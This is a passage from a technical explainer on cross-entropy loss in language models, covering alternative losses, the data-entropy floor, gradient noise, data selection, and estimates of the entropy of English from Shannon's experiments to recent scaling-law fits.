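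The unlikely tokens seem to explain the maths result. When Li and colleagues kept the logarithm but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38.2 per cent, slightly better than with 1 − q. The advantage of 1 − q over the full logarithmic loss was also larger for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters than for one with 3 billion. For a model that is already good at maths, an unlikely token in a worked solution is often noise or another way of phrasing a step.

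These results are consistent with the theorems about proper scores. The maths tests mark answers right or wrong, so a model can score higher by concentrating its probability on its best guess, which 1 − q encourages. Li and colleagues' theoretical analysis uses a similar standard, the chance that a token drawn from the model matches the true one. In the four-word example, a model that puts all its probability on the first word scores 0.5 by that standard, while one that gives the true probabilities scores 0.375. The experiments are good evidence about how to get more right answers from a capable model, but they don't show that 1 − q gives better probabilities.

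The logarithm did better on the puzzles because its gradient is larger when the correct token has a low probability. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient with respect to that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.99 for the logarithm and about 0.01 for 1 − q. The difference is greatest for a network trained from scratch. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token starts at a probability of about 1/50,000, so the gradient for 1 − q would also be about 1/50,000. The logarithm also did better in fine-tuning on languages with little training data.

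Other researchers had reached the same alternative by a different route. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes multiplying each token's logarithmic loss by the model's own probability for that token, treated as a fixed weight. This gives the same update as the loss 1 − q. By October 2026 this loss was common enough that *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) used it and the logarithm as the two standard choices.

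Newer methods try to keep the logarithm where it helps. *GFT* (2026) applies the probability weight only to tokens below a confidence threshold and leaves the others with the full logarithmic loss. The weight protects the model from noisy labels but also slows learning of unfamiliar material. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the opposite, varying α with the model's confidence so that the loss is close to −ln q when the model is unsure and close to 1 − q when it is confident. Confidence here is that of the whole distribution, so a target that contradicts a confident prediction gets little weight, while an unlikely target among many plausible ones keeps most of its weight. In tests on seven base models, the method beat the logarithm in nearly all subject areas. One of the paper's theorems wrongly treats the whole family of losses as proper.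 At α = 1, the theorem would make 0.625 the lowest possible expected loss in the four-word example, but predicting the first word with certainty gives 0.5.

*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cross-entropy loss unchanged and adds a KL-divergence term. This term preserves the base model's relative preferences among the most likely tokens other than the target, so that fine-tuning on one wording doesn't erase the alternatives. Models trained this way outperformed ordinarily fine-tuned ones overall, on both single and repeated attempts, with modest training overhead.

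Li and colleagues suggest that developers choosing between the two basic losses first check the base model's probabilities on examples of the task. High values favour 1 − q and very low ones favour the logarithm. They warn that the check can mislead when a model is confidently wrong, in which case 1 − q would give the least weight to the tokens that could correct it.

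## The entropy of the data as a constant in the loss

A model may assign a low probability to a training token because it has yet to learn to predict it, or because nobody could have predicted it. Cross-entropy includes both kinds of surprise. The unpredictable part is the entropy of the data, H(p). It doesn't change which model minimizes the loss, but it affects how noisy training is and what a reported loss means, and in some settings it isn't constant.

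### The gradient ignores the entropy

Training changes the parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which it reads off from the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. If the data distribution doesn't depend on θ, then

$$\nabla_\theta H(p,q_\theta) = \nabla_\theta H(p) + \nabla_\theta D(p\,\|\,q_\theta) = \nabla_\theta D(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$$

Minimising cross-entropy is therefore equivalent to minimising forward KL, as *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, notes. The two objectives have equal gradients at every θ, so an optimiser that uses only gradients follows the same path for both.

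For a softmax output the gradient has a simple form. Let z be the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, so that ln q(k) = z_k − ln Σ exp(z_j). The loss in a single context, in nats, is then

$$H(p,q) = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_j p(j)\,z_j, \qquad \frac{\partial H(p,q)}{\partial z_k} = q(k) - p(k)$$

In the four-word example, where p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) and the untrained model is uniform, the gradient is (−1/4, 0, 0, 1/4). Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, which raises the score of the first word and lowers that of the fourth.

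### Noise at the optimum

A training program can't compute q − p, because the data give only the word y that followed the context, not p. It uses q − e_y instead, where e_y is the one-hot vector for y. The average of e_y over the data is p, so the average gradient is q − p, but individual gradients can differ from this even for a perfect model. If q = p and the second word occurs, the gradient is (1/2, −3/4, 1/4, 0), which pushes the model away from p. Gradients from the other words cancel this push only on average.

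The size of the noise has an exact formula. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) gives the covariance matrix of a sampled one-hot label as Diag(p) − ppᵀ. Adding up its diagonal gives the noise term in

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q-e_y\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k\big(q(k)-p(k)\big)^2}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{1-\sum_k p(k)^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

The left-hand side is the expected Brier score from the previous section, so the Brier score of a forecast is also the squared length of its cross-entropy gradient. *DEEPO* (2026) derives the noise term alone, for the case q = p. This term is zero only if the next word is certain.

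In the four-word example, the noise is 0.625 and the signal for the uniform model is 0.125. Averaging the gradient over a batch of N independent examples divides the noise by N, so five examples make the two equal. Once training has made every error in q ten times smaller, the signal is 0.00125, and it takes 500 examples to reduce the noise to that level. The noise per example stays the same as the model improves, so progress becomes harder to detect.

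*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) analyzes how training reduces the loss in contexts with k valid next tokens in a vocabulary of d. Without sampling noise, the loss that training can still remove after time t is proportional to k(d − k)/(td). For k much smaller than d this is about k/t, so a context with ten valid continuations takes about ten times as long to reach the same removable loss as a context with one. Sampled labels also add noise, which makes stochastic gradient descent plateau where noise-free descent would keep improving. This plateau is excess loss on top of H(p), and developers can lower it with larger batches or smaller steps.

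Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, measured the noise in language models with extra output heads, which predict tokens beyond the next one. The gradient for such a head has two parts. The first pulls the head towards the model's own next-token prediction for the same position, which is made with access to the intervening text. The second is the error in that next-token prediction plus the sampling noise of the label. The second part made up about 80 per cent of the gradient reaching the shared layers, but its signal-to-noise ratio was roughly a quarter of the first part's. The gap between the two ratios grew from 4.1-fold in a model with 167 million parameters to 4.6-fold in one with 1.2 billion, as expected, since larger models make smaller errors but the labels are just as random.

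### Reading a reported loss

If two models are tested on the same data, their entropy terms cancel:

$$H(p,q_1) - H(p,q_2) = D(p\,\|\,q_1) - D(p\,\|\,q_2)$$

A difference of 0.3 nats in loss is thus a difference of 0.3 nats in KL divergence, whatever the entropy of the data. But the same percentage reduction in loss can correspond to different percentage reductions in KL divergence. If the loss falls by 10 per cent, from 3.0 to 2.7 nats, the KL divergence falls by a fifth when the entropy is 1.5 nats and by three fifths when it is 2.5 nats. A rule such as "stop training when the loss improves by less than 1 per cent" therefore stops earlier on data with a higher entropy.

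Particle physics supplies an extreme case. Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, trained transformers on jets, the sprays of particles that proton collisions produce. They converted each particle into one of 32,768 tokens and trained the models to predict the next. To compare this task with language they defined the learnable window,

$$W = \log V - H(p)$$

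where V is the vocabulary size. It is the distance from the loss of a uniform guess to the floor. They estimated the floor for jets by extrapolating the loss to infinite model size, and took the figures for text from the study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

| In nats per token, unless stated | Jets | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a uniform guess | 10.40 | 10.37 |
| Estimated floor | 7.19 | 1.69 |
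| Learnable window | 3.20 | 8.68 |
| Effective number of choices at the floor | 1,330 | 5.4 |

The smallest jet model in their main comparison, with 25,000 parameters outside its embedding layers, already covered 98.4 per cent of the window. On the fitted curve, increasing the parameter count to 85 million lowers the loss by less than 1 per cent, from about 7.25 to 7.19 nats, but lowers the excess loss by about 97 per cent, from 0.053 to 0.0016 nats. The 97 per cent figure is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the floor, 7.186 to 7.198 nats, is wider than the remaining excess.

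The window is a rough measure of how much structure the data contain. Expanding the four-word vocabulary with four words that never occur would widen the window from 0.5 to 1.5 bits without changing the data. Much of the window may also reflect token frequencies, which a model can learn without using context.

Amram and colleagues suggest that the order of the particles might make jets harder to predict. They sorted the particles by momentum, which doesn't follow the branching process that creates a jet. But by the chain rule, the entropy of a whole jet is the same in any order that can be reconstructed from the others. A better order could still change the estimate of this entropy by helping a model's loss get closer to it.

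In *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) first train a model to predict the next several tokens as an unordered bag. The target gives each token in the bag an equal probability, so a bag of six different tokens has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats. Subtracting this entropy would turn the cross-entropy into a KL divergence. They leave it in because its gradient is zero and standard software can then compute the loss without modification. Their reported loss in that phase is 1.79 nats higher as a result, but the trained model is the same.

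### Why one-hot labels don't make the floor zero

Many accounts of cross-entropy describe the target as a one-hot vector. For example, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* that the "ground-truth distribution" usually takes this form. A one-hot distribution has zero entropy, so this description doesn't explain why a perfect model can't reach a loss of zero.

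The model has to commit to its probabilities before the label arrives, and it must give the same answer every time it sees the same context. Averaging the best loss for each label is different from finding the best average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\min_q\,\big(-\log q(y)\big)\Big] = 0, \qquad \min_q\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] = H(p)$$

Only someone who knew the next word in advance could achieve the zero on the left. The one-hot vector is a sample from p, just as a single toss is a sample from a coin's probabilities.

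Three entropies are involved. The sample in the overfitting example has eight words, with counts of 5, 2 and 1, and we will assume that all eight followed the same context.

| Distribution | Entropy (bits) | Loss that it limits |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 0 | Loss on that example alone |
| The eight labels together | 1.30 | Average training loss |
| The data distribution p | 1.5 | Expected loss on new data |

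Training loss can fall below the entropy of p, but never below the entropy of the empirical distribution. This minimum is very low for language models because most long contexts occur only once in a training set. Such a context has only one observed continuation, so the empirical entropy of the next token is zero. That is why the lookup table for a million documents had a training loss of only 0.02 bits per token. Nearly all of its 20 bits per document come from the opening words, before there are enough of them to identify the document.

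During a first pass through the data, the model predicts each document before training on it. If the documents are independent, the expected loss on that pass is at least the entropy of p, as it is on test data. The loss on a particular test sample can still be lower by chance. A perfect model of the four-word data has a surprisal of 1 bit half the time and 2 bits the other half, so its average over 100 words is below 1.5 bits in nearly half of such samples.

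*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves that if every query has one correct answer, the loss approaches zero only as the gaps between the correct score and the others grow without limit. With noisy labels, the loss reaches its minimum at finite gaps. In the four-word example, the loss is lowest when the scores of the first and second words differ by ln 2, or about 0.69, because one word is twice as likely as the other.

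### When the constant moves

For a model that predicts Y from a context C, H(p) stands for the conditional entropy H(Y | C), which is the minimum expected loss and depends on what C includes. In the earlier weather example, the second day is sunny with probability 0.7, so without further information its entropy is 0.881 bits. Knowing the first day's weather lowers this to 0.690 bits on average. The difference, 0.19 bits, is the mutual information between the two days, and it equals the excess loss of the model that treated them as independent. A model can avoid this excess only if it can see the first day's weather; otherwise the 0.19 bits are part of its minimum loss.

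Extra information lowers the entropy on average, but a particular observation can raise it. After a rainy first day, the second is sunny with probability 1/3, and the entropy rises to 0.918 bits.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, put this effect to use. They trained language models with a second input channel that carries a description F of the text to come, such as its topics. Their theory gives the change in the floor as

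$$H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid C,F) = I(Y;F\mid C)$$

where I is the mutual information between the text and the description once the context is known. A model that ignores the channel can't get below H(Y | C), so the loss rewards the model for using it. People can then steer the model by changing the description. Castillo and colleagues also spliced pieces of different documents together, which raises H(Y | C) and leaves the model more dependent on the channel.

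The lower floor is available only if F comes from the real continuation. When the model generates text, it predicts the description from C, and a guess based on C adds no information to C, so the floor returns to H(Y | C). A loss measured with true descriptions therefore isn't comparable with an ordinary language model's. Test scores can be misleading for the same reason. An older version of the model answered 92 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, when it received features computed from the correct answers. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that this leaks the answers.

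Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the entropy floor into a resolvable part and a subjective part. The resolvable part comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as a company's codebase or a user's preferred style. Retrieval or a better prompt can reduce or eliminate it. The subjective part comes from matters with no settled answer, as in creative writing, and added context cannot remove it. This division helps in deciding whether to scale a model or give it better inputs. However, it assumes that the two kinds of missing information together completely determine the output. Under that assumption, if a person writes down the result of a coin toss, the result has to count as missing context, which is resolvable after the toss but not before it.

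Majumdar's floor for a whole training set is an average over its tasks, so changing the data mixture changes the floor. If a corpus is half code, with a floor of 0.8 nats per token, and half fiction, with a floor of 2.8, the combined floor is 1.8. Raising the share of code to 70 per cent lowers it to 1.4, although no model has improved. These figures assume that the model is given the type of each text. If it has to infer the type from the first few words, the floor is higher by the information that a label would have provided.

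Changing the tokeniser also changes the entropy floor per token. As with perplexity, splitting a text into more tokens lowers the value per token because the same total is divided among more of them. The total stays the same only if the original text can be recovered from the tokens. The jet tokeniser rounds the particles' measurements, so a coarser version would discard more information and lower the total as well.

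### When the data depend on the model

In all these cases the floor is still constant while the model trains. That changes if the model writes or chooses its own training data, because the data distribution then depends on θ. Write it as p_θ. By the product rule, the gradient of the loss has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta H(p_\theta,q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[-\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[-\log q_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

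Ordinary training code computes only the first term. The second term describes how the loss changes because the data change, and it favours parameters that make low-surprisal data more common.

Suppose the model trains on its own samples, so that p_θ = q_θ. The first term is then zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to zero. Ordinary updates leave the model unchanged on average, though sampling noise makes it drift. The loss is now H(q_θ), the model's own entropy, and the second term is its gradient. If a model of a coin gives heads a probability of 0.7, descending this gradient raises the probability towards 1. The loss falls from 0.881 bits to zero and the model produces only heads, without having learned anything about a real coin.

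Selection works in a similar way. Let the model pick documents from a fixed distribution p with weights w_θ(x), so that p_θ(x) is proportional to p(x)w_θ(x). The second term becomes a covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big(-\log q_\theta(x),\; \nabla_\theta \log w_\theta(x)\big)$$

The loss falls whenever the weights on the documents shift towards those the model already predicts well. In the corpus of code and fiction, a model that selected only code for its data could lower its minimum loss from 1.8 to 0.8 nats without getting any better at predicting either.

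A milder version arises when one part of a network provides the target for another. Holding the target fixed while computing each gradient makes its entropy constant within a training step, but the target still changes between steps if the two parts share parameters. Teoh describes the resulting shortcut for extra output heads that learn from the model's own next-token predictions. The heads' predictions and the model's pass through one shared output layer, so the KL divergence can fall because that layer becomes less sensitive to the differences between them. Training the shared layer on real tokens removes the shortcut, since the tokens don't depend on its parameters.

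### Error-entropy

Yan and colleagues use "error-entropy" for a quantity that is easy to confuse with the entropy of the data. It concerns ranks. For each token in a test text, they count how many other tokens the model considered more likely. The count e is 0 if the correct token came first, 1 if it came second, and so on. Let p_e be the share of tokens with count e, and Q_e the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave those tokens. Let C be the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e = Q_e/C. Then the loss splits exactly into three parts:

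$$\text{loss} = H(p_e) + D(p_e\,\|\,q_e) - \log C$$

The first term is the error-entropy. Yan and colleagues call the second self-alignment and log C confidence.

Suppose a model gives four words probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct word ranks first in half of cases, second in a quarter and third in a quarter. The error-entropy is 1.5 bits, the self-alignment is 0.024 and −log₂ C is 0.152, which add up to the cross-entropy of 1.68 bits.

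Here the error-entropy equals the entropy of p, because within a single context the ranks simply relabel the words. With several contexts the two entropies can differ. Suppose "rain" always follows one context and "sun" always follows another, equally common one, but the model ranks "sun" first in both. The data have zero entropy given the context, but the correct word ranks first half the time and second the other half, so the error-entropy is 1 bit.

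Yan and colleagues computed the three parts for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families, whose sizes span five orders of magnitude. They measured how closely each quantity follows a power law in the number of parameters, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains, for all the models together.

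| Quantity | Wikipedia | Web text (C4) | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Error-entropy | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Self-alignment | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

They conclude that error-entropy is the only part that really scales. It makes up nearly 90 per cent of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones, and they think this decline is why the loss falls more slowly than a power law at large sizes.

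The evidence for this is mixed. Error-entropy fits the pooled data only slightly better than cross-entropy, and the pool combines model families with different tokenisers and therefore different loss floors per token. Within families, cross-entropy fits better for Pythia and GPT-2 on web text, and self-alignment follows a power law fairly well for Qwen. The clearest result in favour of error-entropy is GPT-2 on code, where its R² is 0.93, compared with 0.07 for cross-entropy.

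There is also a mathematical difficulty. Given the context, the ranks carry the same uncertainty as the words, provided no two words have equal scores. Writing E for the rank of the correct word, Y for the word and C now for the context,

$$H(E) = H(E\mid C) + I(E;C) = H(Y\mid C) + I(E;C)$$

Error-entropy therefore includes all the entropy of the data and can't fall below it. A pure power law approaches zero, so it must eventually fail for error-entropy, just as it does for cross-entropy. A fixed floor would be enough to explain the slowdown, because any power law plus a constant flattens out on a logarithmic graph. Ranks do have the advantage of staying the same when a model's overall confidence is raised or lowered, which changes its loss. But this also means error-entropy can't show whether the probabilities are any good.

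### Choosing examples by excess loss

If developers have more text than they can train on, choosing the examples with the highest loss, in the hope that the model will learn the most from them, would select a lot of noise. Each digit of a random hexadecimal string, such as an encryption key, has a surprisal of 4 bits under the best possible model, and training can't reduce it. Excess loss, the loss above this minimum, is a better criterion, but nobody knows the minimum for an individual example.

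The usual substitute is a reference model, which has already trained on similar data. The score of an example x is the current model's loss minus the reference model's:

$$-\log q_\theta(x) + \log q_{\text{ref}}(x), \quad\text{with average}\quad D(p\,\|\,q_\theta) - D(p\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy cancels, so the method works without an estimate of it. Suppose the losses in bits per token are as follows.

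| Text | Current model | Reference model | Estimated excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hexadecimal digits | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Familiar licence notice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Chemistry textbook | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Selecting by estimated excess rather than by loss changes the choice from the digits to the textbook. But the estimate is only as good as the reference model. If neither model can predict Finnish text, their losses on a Finnish novel will be about equal and the method will discard it, although a model could learn a great deal from it. If the reference model has memorised a random string, the string will wrongly appear learnable.

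Selecting single tokens instead of documents can also teach the model the wrong frequencies. This happens if the selection depends on which token actually followed the context, because it then removes some outcomes more often than others. A filter based on the estimated entropy of the context avoids this because it treats all outcomes alike. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proposes such a filter to speed up training but leaves testing it to future work.

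### The noisy TV

Surprisal that learning can't remove also causes a problem in reinforcement learning. Some agents receive a curiosity bonus, often the surprisal of what they observe next, so that they explore places they can't yet predict. Suppose such an agent is in a maze with a television and a remote control that switches to one of 32 channels at random. The maze is also surprising at first. Once the agent has learned the layout, the corridors give a bonus of nearly zero, but each press of the button still gives 5 bits, so the agent stops exploring and keeps changing channels.

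When an agent is rewarded for surprisal, its expected bonus is the entropy of its observations plus the KL divergence, and learning removes only the KL divergence. The entropy is harmless for an ordinary language model, which can't influence its training data. But an agent's behaviour determines its data distribution, so maximising surprisal leads it to whatever has the most entropy.

One remedy is to reward the fall in loss instead of its level. If the agent predicts the same observations better from one day to the next, the entropy cancels and the bonus equals the reduction in KL divergence. Once the agent has learned that the television's channels are random, watching them brings no further bonus. However, the agent has to revisit a place to measure its progress, and chance differences between two small samples of noisy observations can look like learning.

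## How much entropy text has

The entropy of the television with 32 random channels, 5 bits per press, follows from its design. Nobody can calculate the entropy of English that way, so researchers estimate it from how well people and programs predict text. The lowest upper bounds fell from about 1.3 bits per character in 1951 to about 0.5 in 2026, although they come from different texts. Researchers disagree about whether these bounds are approaching a fixed number, and about what such a number would mean.

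### Why measurements only give upper bounds

Apart from sampling error, a model's average loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the text's entropy, because the KL divergence is never negative. A better model gives a tighter bound. A lower bound would need an argument that covers every possible predictor.

The best known loss can be far above the entropy. If a good pseudorandom generator expands a secret 256-bit seed into a gigabyte, the entropy is at most 256 bits, but every practical model has a loss of about 8 billion bits. Nobody expects a gap this large for ordinary text, but no measured loss can rule out regularities that all current models miss.

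The text has to be new to the model, because a model can score below the entropy on passages it has memorised. Newness is hard to guarantee for models trained on much of the web, which is one reason recent studies test models on pages that appeared after training ended.

### The entropy rate

The entropy of the next character depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor can see. Let

$$H_n = H(X_{n+1}\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

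be the entropy of a character given the n characters before it. If the statistics of the source are the same at every position, H_n can't rise as n grows, because a predictor can always ignore the extra context. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit, the entropy rate:

$$h = \lim_{n\to\infty} H_n = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

By the chain rule, the joint entropy is the sum of H_0 to H_{n−1}, so dividing it by n gives their average. The two limits agree because the average of a converging sequence has the same limit as the sequence.

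If tomorrow's weather depended only on today's, H_n would reach its limit after one day. Text approaches its limit far more slowly. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, assume that the remaining distance follows a power law:

$$H_n - h \;\propto\; n^{-\gamma}$$

To measure γ, they trained models from scratch on increasingly large parts of two datasets and recorded the loss at each context length. The curves approached the same shape for several architectures, so it seems to be a property of the text. The exponent γ was 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles.

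With an exponent of 0.265, doubling the context removes 17 per cent of the remaining distance to the limit, and removing 90 per cent takes about 6,000 times as much context. The experiments covered a few tens of tokens, so nobody knows if the same exponent holds for whole books. If it does, convergence is too slow for the limit to be observed directly.

### Guessing and betting

In 1951 Shannon measured the entropy of English by asking a person to guess the next character in a passage. The subject saw the preceding 100 characters, in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and kept guessing until correct. Over 100 passages, the first guess was right 80 times and the second 7 times, and one character took 14 guesses.

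The number of guesses gives an upper bound. Imagine that the subject has an identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Someone could send the twin the numbers 1, 1, 4, 1 and so on, and the twin could recover the text from them. The numbers therefore contain as much information as the text. If f_r is the share of characters that took r guesses, the entropy per character is at most

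$$-\sum_{r=1}^{27} f_r\log_2 f_r$$

which is 1.242 bits for Shannon's data. Shannon also derived a lower bound:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{27} r\,(f_r - f_{r+1})\log_2 r$$

with f₂₈ = 0. An ideal subject guesses the most probable character first, then the next most probable, so in any context the probability of needing r guesses falls as r rises. Any such falling distribution is a mixture of distributions that give equal chances to the first r guesses. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, and the entropy of r equal chances is log₂ r. The formula gives 0.648 bits.

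This lower bound holds only if the subject ranks the characters perfectly. Suppose a text consists of one letter repeated forever and the subject guesses in random order. Every number of guesses from 1 to 27 is then equally common, and the formula gives a lower bound of 4.75 bits for a text with zero entropy. Real people guess much better than this, but nobody knows how far they fall short of a perfect ranking.

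The bounds also come from a sample of only 100 characters. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* smooths the counts, because the differences between them are mostly due to chance, and this raises the bounds to 0.678 and 1.431 bits per character. Mahoney then tested the method on a guesser with known probabilities, a compression program reading Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The bounds computed from the program's guesses were 1.416 and 2.448 bits per character, and its loss was 2.061, about 63 per cent of the way from the lower bound to the upper. If the same proportion held for Shannon's subject, that person's loss would be between 1.0 and 1.15 bits per character, depending on the smoothing.

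Guesses show which letters a subject thinks most likely, but not how likely. A reader who is certain of the next letter and one who gives it a 40 per cent chance may both guess it first. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet instead. A subject divided the available money among the 27 characters, and the money on the right one came back multiplied by 27. As Kelly had shown, the growth rate of the capital is then log₂ 27 minus the subject's cross-entropy, so the experimenter can calculate the cross-entropy from the final sum. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report that this gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits per character on the text Shannon had used. They put the guessing bounds for that text at 0.6 and 1.3. At a cross-entropy of 1.25 bits, the capital doubles about 3.5 times per character.

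### Programs in place of people

These experiments covered very little text because people are slow. In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM measured the loss of a trigram model, a program that predicts each word from the two before it, on nearly six million characters. Using counts from 583 million words, the model gave an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts named after Brown University. This bound was looser than the one from human readers, although the comparison is inexact because the IBM figure also covers capital letters and punctuation. The IBM group hoped it would be the first in a series of falling bounds.

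Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used Llama-3.3-70B to measure the total surprisal of each of 925 short stories from Reddit. They plotted surprisal against story length and fitted a line with a slope of 2.56 nats (3.69 bits) per token. They assumed three to four characters per token, which gives 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character.

They also tried to explain the number. A language model divided each story into at most four coherent chunks, then divided each chunk in the same way, down to single tokens, to form a tree. The chunk sizes resembled those from a simple random process, whose trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. If the trees of real stories were this unpredictable, 2.5 nats per token would be a lower bound on the stories' entropy, since a story determines its own tree. But matching the chunk sizes at each level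 doesn't show that the trees as a whole are equally random. And if they were, only 0.06 nats per token would remain for the choice of words, which is hard to believe, because you can infer almost nothing about the words from the shape of the tree.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, needed an estimate of the entropy floor to study how much of a model's excess loss one can remove by averaging several models. On educational web text, with at most 512 bytes of context, the best model they tested was Kimi-K2-Base, at 0.638 bits per byte. They extrapolated from the losses of released models to a floor of 0.593. (A byte is one character in nearly all English text.)

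They ran a separate test on 96 passages from a web crawl of August 2026, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte. The table lists these measurements with the earlier ones.

| Predictor | Text | Upper bound, bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Person guessing, 1951 | Passages from a book | 1.3 |
| People betting, 1978 | The same text | 1.25 |
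| Trigram model, 1992 | Brown Corpus | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 2026 | Reddit fiction | 0.92 to 1.23 |
| Kimi-K2-Base, 2026 | Educational web pages, short contexts | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, 2026 | Web pages from August 2026 | 0.48 |

Differences between neighbouring rows of the table are poor evidence of progress, because the texts differ in difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had a loss of 0.69 bits per byte on C4, a cleaned collection of older web pages, but 0.57 on the pages from August 2026. The model can't have memorised the newer pages, so they are probably easier to predict.

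### Ten thousand characters of context

Shannon thought that the entropy per character levelled off at around 100 characters of context. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted another curve equally well. On that curve, entropy keeps falling in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of characters of context, so the entropy rate would be zero. Shannon's data stopped at 100 characters, so nobody could tell which curve was right.

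Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, extended the curve to about 10,000 characters. They used three open models (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. For each position in tens of thousands of long web pages from C4, they recorded the code length of the actual next token, then averaged over the pages.

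At 100 characters the averages were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly to the end of the range, with no sign of a plateau, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. But the averages fell much more slowly than Hilberg's curve, which would drop from 1 bit at 100 characters to 0.1 bits at 10,000.

A falling curve means the models get useful information from text thousands of characters back. Scheibner and colleagues looked for the same effect without a model by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. They found that characters thousands of positions apart still shared a small amount of information. This information could come from the topic or style of the page rather than a direct link between distant passages, but a model can use it either way.

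The added context may not account for all of the fall. The web samples began near the top of each page, so the characters with the most context were also the furthest down the page, where text may be more repetitive. But the fall also appeared in Wikipedia text, where the samples included later pieces of long articles, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Poetry differed from web text and Wikipedia in that its code length was much higher and seemed to reach a real plateau. Perhaps a poem's earlier lines stop being informative sooner than a web page's earlier paragraphs. Scheibner and colleagues warn that the difference could also arise if the models saw less poetry in training and learned less about its long-range structure.

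Cagnetta and colleagues object that these models were measured on text other than their training data, so their losses can't converge to the entropy of the training distribution. This is correct, but the bounds still hold, because a model's loss on web pages it hasn't memorised is an upper bound on the entropy of those pages, whatever it trained on. The mismatch does matter for the shape of the curve, since a model that uses long contexts badly could produce a plateau that isn't in the text's entropy.

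### Extrapolating to infinite scale

Instead of waiting for better models, one can measure how the loss falls as models grow and extrapolate. The most common formula is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as models grow and the third as they see more data, so E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. If the formula holds at every scale and the models could in principle represent p exactly, E is the entropy floor.

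In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs in the study that produced Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit for the research group Epoch AI. They didn't have the original data, so they read the losses of 240 runs off the colours of the points in a published figure, to within about 0.01 nats. Their constants differ from the originals mainly in the floor and the data term.

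| Constant | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Model size, A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| Model size, α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| Data, B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| Data, β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original fit had stopped too early. Fitting means adjusting the five constants until the total error over all runs is as small as possible. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. This doesn't change the best constants, but it makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the improvements fell below the level at which the optimiser stops. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this explanation. The same mistake had given them confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

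Rounding made the published formula even worse. The paper gave β as 0.28, but a comment in its source files gave 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the third term by 13 per cent.

The table compares predictions from the two formulas, using the unrounded constants of the original.

| Loss in nats per token | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 |
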